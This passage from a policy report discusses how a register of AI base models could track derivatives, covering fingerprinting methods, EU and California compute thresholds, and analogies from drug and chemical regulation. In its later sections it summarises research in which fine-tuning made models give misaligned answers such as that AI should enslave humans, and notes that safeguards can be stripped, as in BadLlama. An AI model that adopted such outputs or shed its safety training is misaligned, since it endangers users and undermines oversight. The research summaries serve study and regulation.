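The best-measured case of makers changing products to avoid a list involves variants of fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid. That list is part of criminal law. Nobody registers an illegal drug, and suppliers would hide from officials however the list was written, so the figures are evidence of how makers respond to a definition, not of how well registration works.

The US Drug Enforcement Administration used to ban fentanyl variants individually, and suppliers moved on to variants it had not yet named. In February 2018 the agency issued a temporary order covering every substance related to fentanyl in specified ways. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) that law enforcement encounters with such substances fell by 89 per cent, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019.

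These are counts of encounters, so one popular variant could account for thousands of them. European figures come closer to counting new variants. The EU's drugs agency recorded eight fentanyl variants for the first time in 2016, ten in 2017 and six in 2018. China, where many of the suppliers were based, banned fentanyl variants as a class in May 2019. At most one of the seven new opioids reported to the agency in 2023 was a fentanyl variant, and none of the seven reported in 2024 was.

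The class-wide bans probably explain part of the decline, but several other factors may have contributed. The DEA had already banned some of the most common variants individually in 2016 and 2017. The American figures compare an unusually bad period with the one after it, so some decline was likely anyway. China's ban also took effect in the middle of the later period, so the American order cannot explain the whole decline.

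Perhaps most important, Mexican groups were producing ordinary fentanyl cheaply and in bulk, which left less demand for variants posted from China. Ordinary fentanyl had been illegal without a prescription all along, so these groups were not choosing their product to stay off a list. US deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone rose from about 28,500 in 2017 to about 36,400 in 2019, so the class-wide order on variants did not make the drug supply safer overall.

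Suppliers also moved outside the banned class. Six of the seven new opioids in the European figures for 2023, and all seven in 2024, were nitazenes, a separate family that the fentanyl bans do not cover. The Taliban's 2022 ban on growing opium poppies may also explain the shift, since it threatened Europe's heroin supply and may have made any strong substitute attractive. But the move from one family to another soon after the first became illegal is hard to explain without the bans. Under the class-wide rule, suppliers had to switch to a different family rather than a close relative, and governments are now banning that family as a class too. China did so in July 2025.

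The US made its own class-wide ban permanent the same month. Critics had objected that it would punish people for substances that nobody had tested. Their objection had some basis, because when federal scientists tested some members of the class, at least one appeared to act more like naloxone, the drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Prosecutors had made little use of the temporary order. The Government Accountability Office counted only eight federal cases by the end of 2020. There may have been so few because the order deterred suppliers, or because most of them were selling something else.

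### When an old entry is worth having

The US began to review new chemicals in 1979, but Congress had exempted chemicals already on the market. About 62,000 of these exempt chemicals went onto the inventory. A company whose product matches one of those entries still avoids the review for new chemicals.

This exemption also covered some nanomaterials. Manufacturers had learned to make familiar substances such as titanium dioxide in extremely small particles, which can be more reactive than larger ones and may reach parts of the body that larger ones do not. In January 2008 the EPA decided that a nanoscale form is an existing chemical if it has the same molecular identity as one on the inventory, regardless of particle size. But carbon nanotubes did need review, because the agency regarded their arrangement of carbon atoms as different from that of graphite.

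The EPA was following its statute, and its decision was easy to apply but a poor guide to risk. Nanotubes faced review and nanoscale metal oxides did not, though nobody had shown that every nanotube was more dangerous than every such oxide. Environmental groups objected that a material sold for its new properties should not count as old when officials ask about its safety. Their complaint seems fair, though the statute was probably a better target than the EPA's decision.

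There is little sign that companies made particles smaller to exploit the decision. Sunscreen makers wanted nanoscale titanium dioxide because it is transparent on the skin, and the inventory happened to spare them a review.

Both the US and the EU eventually asked for more information without changing what counts as the same substance. Since 2017, the EPA has required makers of many nanoscale materials to report once on their production, uses and any known hazards. The EU went further by requiring companies, since January 2020, to describe the nanoforms of a substance within its existing REACH registration and show that their safety data cover these forms. A nanoform is, roughly, a form in which at least half the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Companies may group similar nanoforms if they can justify it. The EU rules gave ECHA the legal basis it had lacked in the silicate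 dispute, when its Board of Appeal objected to undefined terms such as "form".

The EU keeps old and new forms of a substance under one number while recording differences that matter for safety. But this depends on companies disclosing that they make nanoforms, and in early 2020 ECHA said it had received data on far fewer substances than it expected.

Chemicals made from plastic waste raise a similar problem, but with impurities rather than particle size. Some companies heat waste plastic until it breaks down into an oil, which refineries can turn into fuels and raw materials for new plastic. The waste may contain flame retardants, heavy metals or PFAS, and traces could remain in the product. If the product is a single well-defined molecule, US law treats it as the same chemical whether it came from crude oil or plastic waste. Whether a complex refinery stream counts as the same chemical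 is more debatable, because the inventory names of these streams often include the source or the process. A company benefits if its stream fits an existing petroleum entry, because it then avoids review.

In 2022 the EPA reviewed 18 fuels and other products that Chevron planned to make from plastic waste at its refinery in Mississippi, and approved them with conditions. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported the following year that the agency had calculated a one-in-four lifetime risk of cancer from breathing one fuel's emissions. The EPA said its assumptions were deliberately cautious and the true risk was much lower. In 2024, after local residents sued, the agency moved to withdraw the approval.

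In June 2023 the EPA proposed to get around the naming problem by requiring companies to notify it before making any of the 18 products from plastic waste containing certain contaminants, such as lead, dioxins or PFAS. US law allows this because it treats a "significant new use" of a chemical much like a new chemical. The change in raw material would trigger the review even though the product kept its name. But the proposal covered only those 18 products, so it would not have applied to a plastic-derived chemical that a company had matched to some other entry.

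It is unclear how many such chemicals are already on sale. A company that considers its product to be on the inventory does not have to ask the EPA to confirm this, so a doubtful claim of sameness may leave no record. The evidence is therefore better for switches to a different chemical than for the use of old names. Scientists can eventually find a replacement chemical in rivers and urine, but a new chemical sold under an old name looks to officials like a familiar one from another producer.

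### Evasion or substitution?

Timing is weak evidence of intent, because honest companies also change their products soon after a restriction. Better evidence is whether the maker had a reason for the change apart from the list, and whether it told the authorities about it. Receipt-paper makers needed some replacement for BPA, and DuPont notified the EPA of GenX. But sellers of unlisted synthetic stimulants in the US marketed them as "bath salts" and labelled the packets "not for human consumption", although they and their customers knew what the contents were for.

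That label had a legal purpose. Under a 1986 US law, prosecutors can treat an unlisted drug as a banned one if it is "substantially similar" to a listed drug and the seller intends people to consume it. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a case about bath salts, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove what the defendant knew about the substance. This kind of rule protects innocent people, but each case needs expert witnesses on similarity and evidence of the seller's knowledge and intent. That may be acceptable in a criminal trial, but an agency handling thousands of registrations a year could not work that way. Neither class-wide listing nor the EU's reporting of nanoforms requires such case-by-case proof.

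## Can a register be built on base weights?

An agency with thousands of entries needs a rule for deciding whether two models are the same, one it can apply without calling expert witnesses each time. Base weights look promising because they are numbers in a file that a computer can compare. There are also few base models to register. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined 21 public models with the same architecture, which came from only six base models.

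Faults can also pass from a base model to everything people build on it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that the dataset underlies the image generator Stable Diffusion and many generators derived from it, which nobody could list in full. A register of base models with lineage records would at least have supplied a partial list.

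Derivatives inherit a base model's safety less reliably than its faults. BadLlama was derived directly from Llama 2 but lacked its safety training, so a good test result in a base model's entry is weak evidence about its derivatives.

A register built on base weights depends on officials being able to tell which base a model came from. The three main ways to do this are hashing the file, comparing the weights statistically, and testing the model's outputs.

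### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit in the file gives a different one. A developer could enter the hash when registering a model, and an official with a copy of the file could use ordinary software to check that it matches. Two different files are so unlikely to share a hash that officials could ignore the possibility.

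A hash identifies a file, but people constantly make new files from the same model. The hash no longer matches if someone saves the weights in another format, compresses the model by rounding them to lower precision, or trains it for one more step. Changes of format are fairly easy to deal with. As Cesarano and Monperrus note, converting the same file in the same way typically gives the same result, so an official could convert the registered file and hash that too. This might also work for a few standard methods of rounding, but it can't work for further training, because the official would have to repeat the training exactly.

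A matching hash would show an official that a file is the registered one, but not whether the entry gives the model's training data or compute correctly, because nobody can retrain a large model and get exactly the same weights. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer could also submit the hash of one file and run another. Hashes are therefore most useful for finding exact copies of open weights.

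### Comparing weights

Zhu and colleagues' method relies on the random numbers a network starts with before training. The units within a layer have no natural order, so if two models started from separate random numbers, the twelfth unit in one will resemble the twelfth in the other only by chance. Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally leaves the units where they were. The researchers pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measure how closely the pairing follows the original order.

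Because the order is arbitrary, they can calculate exactly how often two unrelated models would line up that well by chance, a probability called a p-value. Their 21 models formed 210 pairs, of which 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. Many of the p-values were too small for a computer to store as an ordinary number. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta used for Llama 2. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

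They then trained two models on the same data from different random starts, which is a harder test for false matches than comparing models from different companies. The method correctly treated them as unrelated.

The basic version of the test works only if both models have the same architecture. A second version works across architectures, and it identified which layers Meta had kept when it cut the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 down to a smaller model. This version doesn't give exact p-values, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as exact p-values would be.

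Neither version depends on the file format. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the better evidence for lower precision. Their method needs access to the model's internal states while it runs. They feed 200 short texts into each model and record how strongly each layer changes the internal state, how that strength differs from the layer before, and how far the state has moved from its starting point. They compared 14 base and instruction-tuned models with a pool of 56 from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged and low-precision versions, and classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs correctly.

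The other methods they tried on the same models did worse:

- Two that compare weights more directly made no false matches but missed 6 and 8 per cent of the related pairs. One of them could not handle the low-precision models at all.
- Three that compare the internal states themselves found every related pair, but also wrongly matched between 71 and 100 per cent of the unrelated ones.

Tang and colleagues attribute the false matches partly to a statistical bias and partly to the tendency of models trained on similar text to develop similar internal states. With 200 samples, a standard measure gave two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976 out of 1, which fell to 0.001 after correction for the bias. The comparison of methods is a little harsh, since it used a cut-off of 0.5 for all of them, and a higher one would probably have improved the results of at least one of the three methods.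 A regulator choosing a method should still look first at how it performs on unrelated models, because a method that matches every pair of models will also find every real derivative.

Distillation is the main gap in a register based on weights. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a student model as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights, even if it learned everything from the teacher's outputs. The student would therefore be listed as a new base model with no parent. A company that wanted to avoid a troublesome entry could distil the model instead of fine-tuning it, although it would have to pay for extra training.

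### Testing outputs

Most commercial models run on servers where an official, like any customer, sees only the answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) identifies a base model from its mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Correct answers would be poor evidence because most good models share them. The base model's fingerprint consists of forty questions that it gets wrong confidently, with the same wrong answer when the options are reordered, and that an unrelated model answers differently.

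Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, again including fine-tuned, merged, distilled and low-precision versions. Their method identified 87.8 per cent of the related pairs, with the cut-off set so that 1 per cent of unrelated pairs matched wrongly. Four older methods identified between 7 and 19 per cent. Much of that gap arose because the test often put questions to a base model as plain text and to its derivatives as chat messages. When they used plain text throughout, the best older method identified 82 per cent and the new method 90 per cent.

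When they also varied the instructions, added retrieved documents and changed the randomness settings, the method still found 93.5 per cent of related pairs, so it seems to work well despite ordinary differences between products. The 1 per cent false-match rate is less certain because it rests on six or seven mistakes among only 672 unrelated pairs in the main experiment.

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) report a different kind of error. They gave 32 models the same 250 prompts and compared each model's 20 most likely next words. They scored the overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (identical lists).

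| Relationship between the two models | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.39 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 |

The first two rows rest on only three pairs each, but they suggest that shared training data can leave as strong a mark as shared weights. Wu and colleagues found the same effect in models that other organisations had trained on that data, even with a different architecture. Such a match is an error for a register based on weights, but correct for an official trying to find every model trained on a dataset like LAION-5B.

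Output tests are also better at finding a model's family than its parent. Wu and colleagues tried to identify the bases of five models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by training existing bases on its own model's outputs. Their test ranked the real base first for one model and second for the other four. For one of those four, the top match was another DeepSeek model made the same way from a different base, so training on the same model's outputs may also have made the two similar.

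Lower precision reduced the overlap less. Rounding the weights to 8 bits left an overlap of 0.92 with the original, and rounding to 4 bits left 0.82 to 0.85. But the two most similar distinct models in the pool scored 0.81, so a 4-bit copy is barely distinguishable from a close relative. File format doesn't affect any output test because it doesn't change the model's output.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of training examples to distinguish models derived from a base model from models trained separately on the same data. Developers normally shuffle their data, and a trained model tends to give slightly higher probabilities to text from late in its training. The researchers check whether a suspect model shows this pattern for the base model's particular order. A model trained on the same data in a different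 order would match only by chance, and they can calculate the probability of such a match.

They tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open research models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases the p-value was about one in 100 million or lower. But the test requires the base developer's record of the order of its training data, which commercial developers rarely publish. A register could require developers to deposit this record in confidence, and a random sample of training examples with their positions in the order would be enough. The official also needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to those examples, or must estimate them from many of its answers.

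### Two million models

Even a 1 per cent false-match rate produces many false matches when an official checks many models. If the official searched two million public models for every derivative of one base, the test would produce about 20,000 false matches. If 1,000 of those models really were derivatives, a test as good as Zhang and colleagues' would find 878 of them, and only about one match in 24 would be correct.

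Checking one product against the whole register is a smaller job, but it also produces false matches. With 200 base models on file, an official should expect about two for every product. The test is much more useful when the official already has some reason to suspect a particular base. If other evidence puts the chance that a product uses that base at 50 per cent, a match raises it to nearly 99 per cent.

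Tang and colleagues' perfect score doesn't remove the difficulty either. A method that makes no mistakes on 672 unrelated pairs could still have a true false-match rate as high as about 0.45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Across two million models, that rate would produce about 9,000 false matches. The real uncertainty is greater because the pairs reuse the same 14 models. None of those models had more than about 14 billion parameters, while the largest public ones have over a trillion.

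Exact p-values are a better solution. With a cut-off of one in 100 million, two million comparisons would produce 0.02 false matches on average. But most methods can't provide exact p-values. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the field for relying on cut-offs chosen by experience, or naming the closest candidate, without a statistical guarantee.

Officials could combine the methods. For open models, they could use an output test to draw up a shortlist, then download the weights of the 20,000 or so matches and compare them directly. For models on private servers, they would have to ask each company for access, which is only realistic for a short list. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the sole basis for enforcement, and recommend reading them alongside licences and development records. People can also alter a model to defeat these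 tests, and some tests withstand this better than others.

### Cursor and Kimi

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a popular coding tool, released a model called Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credited the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run", which it said provided a far stronger base for the next stage of training. It did not mention whose model Cursor had continued to train.

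The base model was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Accounts differ on who discovered this. VentureBeat credits an outside developer, who routed Cursor's traffic through their own server and found the model's name in it within hours of the launch. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees. Moonshot confirmed the link on 20 March, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

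Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) is much more open. It names the base model, Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, and explains that Cursor chose it after comparing several candidates' knowledge of code. Cursor trained it further on a large body of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on realistic programming tasks. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total compute. The Decoder reports the same fraction as a share of pre-training. If eWeek's version is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had, which may be enough to justify a separate entry for Composer 2.

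If Moonshot had been required to file, a register of base models alone would have listed Kimi K2.5 but not linked it to Cursor. Customers would have learned of the link on launch day only if Cursor had also been required to name its model's parent, which would have taken one line on a form. China has a similar rule that an application must display the filed model it calls, but it might not cover a model retrained as heavily as Cursor's.

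It's less clear that an official could have caught a false answer. A hash would not have helped, because Cursor's training changed the weights. Composer 2's weights were not public, so without special access the official could only have tested its outputs. Nobody seems to have tried such tests on a model this large with this much additional training. Even Llemma, an extreme case in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, received far less additional training than its base had received. The outside developer didn't need statistical tests because the base's name appeared in the traffic.

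The parent field would have stayed useful after the launch. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built its next version, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi weights. If someone had found a serious fault in Kimi K2.5, officials could have used that field to identify both products.

### What should an entry store, and who can check it?

In 2024 Anka Reuel and colleagues reviewed the open technical problems in AI governance. One was how to keep track of a model that its developer goes on changing after release, as Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, recall. For a register, this means deciding what to store about a changing model and how to verify it. The first part now has a reasonable answer:

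| What the developer deposits | What an official can check with it | Access the official needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights file | Whether a file is an exact copy | The file |
| Names of any parent models | Whether the stated lineage agrees with the tests below | As for those tests |
| The weights, or a record of how each layer changes the model's internal state | Whether another model descends from this one | The other model's weights or internal states |
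| A random sample of training examples, with their positions in the training order | The same, with a known rate of false matches | The probabilities the other model gives to those examples |
| The model's answers to a few dozen unusual questions | Whether a product on a private server deserves a closer look | An ordinary customer account |

A registry could fit two million of Tang and colleagues' fingerprints on one hard disk, since each takes up less than 0.3 megabytes. Image generators need slightly different records. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) recommends storing one fingerprint for each base model at each image resolution, along with a note of the decoder, the component that produces the final picture, because the resolution and the decoder can both shift the fingerprint. It also suggests adding a model as a new branch if it is far from every base on file. An agency could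 use that rule to create a provisional entry for an open model that nobody had registered.

Verifying changes is harder. All the methods in the table rely on features that survive modification, so they are bad at detecting that a model has been modified. Richardeau and colleagues, some of whom work at PEReN, a French government office that helps regulate digital platforms, tried to detect the modifications themselves. They ask a model to write a random sequence made up of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Language models are poor at randomness, and how they fail varies with the weights, the precision, the standing instructions and the settings.

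The researchers collected these sequences from 237 configurations of 25 open-weight models. With 32 queries they identified the right configuration 77 per cent of the time, compared with at most 33 per cent for an older method that they adapted to the task. They seldom got the base model wrong, and most of their mistakes confused two configurations of the same model. This is encouraging for a register of base weights, at least while every candidate is already in the register.

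The method worked much less well on configurations that were not on file. When the researchers held back a tenth of the configurations to stand in for new versions, it flagged only 41 per cent of the samples from them, and only 23 per cent of its flags were correct. A regulator using it to spot unreported updates would miss more than half of them and spend most of its time on false alarms. The method also assumes that the company isn't trying to defeat the test.

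Better access would help, but the authorities may not get it quickly. As Richardeau and colleagues read the EU's AI Act, the authorities can request full access to a general-purpose model only if they show that it is necessary and proportionate, and they should expect delays over security and intellectual property. Even with full access, they could confirm which model another came from, but not how much compute or what data the developer had used. Cesarano and Monperrus say that the existing systems for signing and tracing software can't represent a model with several parents from different organisations, which merging often produces.

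A hosted model can change without notice. In a test of whether GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, its score dropped from 84 per cent to 51 per cent within three months, and OpenAI had published no list of changes. If the base weights stayed the same, the model's entry in a register of base models would have remained correct without recording the change.

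## When should a modified model get its own entry?

Under current EU rules, the version of GPT-4 that scored 84 per cent on a prime-number test and the version that scored 51 per cent would count as the same model, however much OpenAI had retrained it in between. If another company had done the retraining, whether the result counted as a new model would depend mainly on how much computation the retraining used.

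### The Commission's draft and final rules

The preamble to the AI Act says that fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when this happens. The Commission has proposed two answers.

The first was in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a draft from April 2025. Models from separate large pre-training runs were "distinct models", and each needed its own documentation, summary of training data and risk assessment. Models that one company developed from the same run were normally "model versions", and the company only had to update those documents to cover them.

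A modified version counted as a distinct model if the modification used more than a third of the compute at which the EU AI Act's duties begin. The AI Office was then proposing that the basic duties begin at 10^22 FLOP, so the threshold for a modification was about 3×10^21 FLOP. The stricter duties on models with systemic risk begin at 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold for those was about 3×10^24 FLOP. The same thresholds applied to other companies that modified the model.

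Three months after the AI Office warned that its approach to versions was "especially likely to change", the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) dropped the distinction between versions and distinct models. The Commission reasoned that distillation, compression and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. A model's lifecycle now begins with the large pre-training run, and everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and continue assessing systemic risks for as long as the model is in use.

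A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission presumes such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission made the threshold relative because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so using a third of the original compute means training on about a third as many tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be another 5 trillion.

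Few modifiers use close to that much compute. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and that even then they need to document only their own changes. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the guidelines give such a modifier all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

Cursor's Composer 2 would probably be one of the exceptions. Cursor's own training used about nine times the Commission's compute threshold, according to eWeek's figures.

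The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission does not seem to have revised the one-third rule since July 2025, but it can now enforce the duties that depend on that rule. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect. Separate guidelines on when a high-risk system has changed substantially were still pending in June, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE.

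If a register keeps all of a provider's changes under one model, a company cannot escape a bad record by fine-tuning the model slightly and calling it new. But one entry may then cover years of releases with very different abilities, so it is only useful if officials can see its history. It is also unclear whether a model stays under the same entry when its provider continues pre-training it on trillions of new tokens. The Commission describes the large pre-training run as the one that builds a model's general capabilities, and a long enough second run could do that too.

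### An example with numbers

Suppose a company trains a base model with 3×10^25 FLOP, and somebody then uses 5×10^24 FLOP, a sixth as much, to modify it.

| Who makes the change | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The original provider | A distinct model, because the change exceeds about 3×10^24 | The same model |
| Another company that knows the original compute | Becomes a provider, for the same reason | Does not become a provider, because the line is 10^25 |
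| Another company that cannot know or estimate it | Becomes a provider, for the same reason | Becomes a provider, because the line is about 3.3×10^24 |

The last row comes from a fallback in the guidelines. If a modifier cannot estimate the original compute of a model that carries systemic risk, the Commission uses a third of the 10^25 threshold instead. Two companies could therefore make the same change to the same model, and only the one that could not estimate the original compute would have to notify the Commission and assess systemic risks.

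The discrepancy grows with the size of the base model. If the base model was trained with 10^26 FLOP, a modifier who knows that figure can use ten times as much compute as one who does not. To enforce the rule, an inspector would have to establish both what the modifier did and what it could have worked out about the base model's compute. A register could remove this problem by publishing the training compute of each base model. Providers already include this figure in their notifications to the Commission, though some will regard it as a trade secret.

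Even a published figure would be approximate. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30 per cent margin of error, so the provider in the example could report anything from about 2.3×10^25 to 4.3×10^25 FLOP. The modifier's threshold would therefore fall somewhere between 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 FLOP. A modification using 5×10^24 FLOP is below that range, but one using 9×10^24 FLOP could be above or below the threshold.

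### Do successive changes add up?

The guidelines do not address a modifier that makes several smaller changes. If a company uses 20 per cent of the original compute in January and another 20 per cent in June, the changes together exceed a third, but neither does alone. It is also unclear whether the "original model" for the June change is the one the provider released or the January version. If it is the January version, a company could keep each change just under a third of the previous version's compute and still reach 4.2 times the original compute after five rounds.

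The Commission insists on case-by-case assessment and would probably count the changes together if one company had obviously split a larger modification into smaller ones. Counting them together would be harder if three companies in a row each modified the previous one's model. Each modification might stay below the threshold, even though the last model could differ greatly from the first.

The guidelines also leave out a safeguard that was in the AI Office's draft, under which a modifier took on the systemic-risk duties if the compute used for the original model and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, and another uses 2×10^24 FLOP to modify it. The total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP, but the second company does not become a provider because it used less than a third of the original compute. If the first company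 had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission, because providers must keep a running total of compute for as long as the model exists.

This gap affects base models between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Below that range, a modifier would have to use more than a third of the original compute to reach 10^25 in total. The Commission can still designate a model that falls into the gap, but it would first have to learn that the model exists. A better rule would add up all the training since the last full entry, whoever did it. ECHA similarly uses the combined tonnage when a company splits one product across two registrations.

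### California's two tests

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that set a fixed threshold for when a fine-tuned model counts as new. Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. A fine-tuned version of one of these would have been a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise it would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to guard against the serious harms it might cause.

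A threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP is 30 per cent of the original compute for the smallest covered model, close to the Commission's third, but only 3 per cent for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. A fixed threshold is easier to apply, because a modifier needs to know only its own compute and costs. But as base models grew, it would have counted more and more fine-tunes as new models, even if they used no more data than before.

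The bill made somebody responsible for every derivative, which the Commission's rule does not guarantee. Open-weight developers objected that they could not control what strangers did with their models. But they were objecting to liability, and their argument would be much weaker against a register that only recorded the link between a derivative and the original model.

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model can therefore cross the threshold of 10^26 operations after its first release. The law requires a new transparency report when a model is "substantially modified", but does not define that phrase. It defines a frontier developer by the compute the developer itself has used or plans to use, so a company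 that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model seems to fall outside the law.

If "substantially" is left undefined, it can cover changes that a compute threshold would miss, such as a modification that uses little compute but gives a model a dangerous skill. But the developer decides first whether a change is substantial, and a prosecutor who disagreed would have to argue about the word's meaning in court.

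### How much can a small change do?

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1, built from the same base model, a month later. DeepSeek reports that training V3 took about 2.79 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and that the work leading to R1 took another 147,000, about 5 per cent as many. Chip-hours are only a rough guide to FLOP, and neither figure includes earlier research.

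That 5 per cent raised the score on AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics competition for American school students, from 39 to 80 per cent. In competitive programming, V3 did better than about half of human contestants and R1 better than 96 per cent. R1's release also contributed to a fall of almost $600 billion in Nvidia's market value in a day. Under the Commission's rule, V3 and R1 are one model because DeepSeek made both. If another company had made R1 from the same base, R1 would have been far below the one-third threshold.

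Compute may become a better guide as developers spend more of it on the later stages of training. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* cites an estimate that these stages accounted for 40 per cent of the compute behind OpenAI's o1. That would be two thirds as much as pre-training used, and well above the Commission's threshold if a different company had done the later training.

Much smaller changes can affect how a model behaves. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a wider set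 of questions, the rate was about 6 per cent. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but the user had asked for insecure code for a security class.

Betley and colleagues also found the effect, though weaker, in an open model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Alibaba trained the base model on at least 18 trillion tokens, so the one-third threshold would be at least 6 trillion. Even if each of the 6,000 fine-tuning examples were 1,000 tokens long, the fine-tuning would have used only 6 million tokens, a millionth of that amount.

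Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on dangerous sports. Up to 40 per cent of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 500 million parameters. Researchers at OpenAI largely reversed it by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. If every large change in behaviour required a new entry, a developer who caused the effect and then reversed it could have to file two entries in one afternoon, even though the final model would be much like the original.

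These experiments used deliberately bad training data, so they do not show that ordinary fine-tuning usually goes wrong. But safety training is easy to lose by accident. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets also weakened models' refusals, though less than harmful data did. A hobbyist can also deliberately remove an open model's safeguards, as BadLlama and many later models have shown.

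Lowering the compute threshold would not solve this problem. A threshold low enough to cover a fine-tune on 6,000 examples would also cover almost everybody who has ever fine-tuned a model. The Commission's one-third threshold is a reasonable way to decide who has done enough work to share a large developer's duties, but it is a poor test of whether the safety results in the original entry still apply.

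### Measuring the change in behaviour

The Commission's research centre published Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues' (2025) study of the alternative, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They concede that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They propose testing the model before and after the change, and suggest two ways to compare the results.

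One way to measure how far a modified model has moved from the original is to score each version in four broad areas of ability and add up the differences. If one update raises a model's score by 1 point in the first area, and the next raises it by another point there and by half a point in the second area, the total distance from the original is 2.5, the sum of the two updates' distances, 1 and 1.5. The distances add up this way as long as later changes do not reverse earlier ones, which would let a regulator keep track of a long series of small updates. A company could not exploit the measure by splitting up a change, provided that the regulator always compared the latest version with the one in the register.

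The other way is to compare individual answers to multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the original and the modified model each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, they would match about 65 per cent of the time. If they actually match 90 per cent of the time, κ is about 0.71, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

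Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer ability scores because these capture broad changes and depend less on the choice of questions. But ability scores could easily miss the effect that Betley and colleagues found, since a model can become hostile without getting better or worse at mathematics. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same, and they leave measuring tendencies to future work. They also leave the threshold for each method to policymakers, and acknowledge that the testing may be "moderately burdensome".

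To reduce that burden, the researchers suggest looking for indicators that are easier to measure, such as compute, cost or the amount and variety of data. A regulator would apply one method of modification at different strengths to several models, measure how their behaviour changes, and check whether the indicator predicts the change. It would need separate results for each method. Adding a skill is also much harder than removing one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects.

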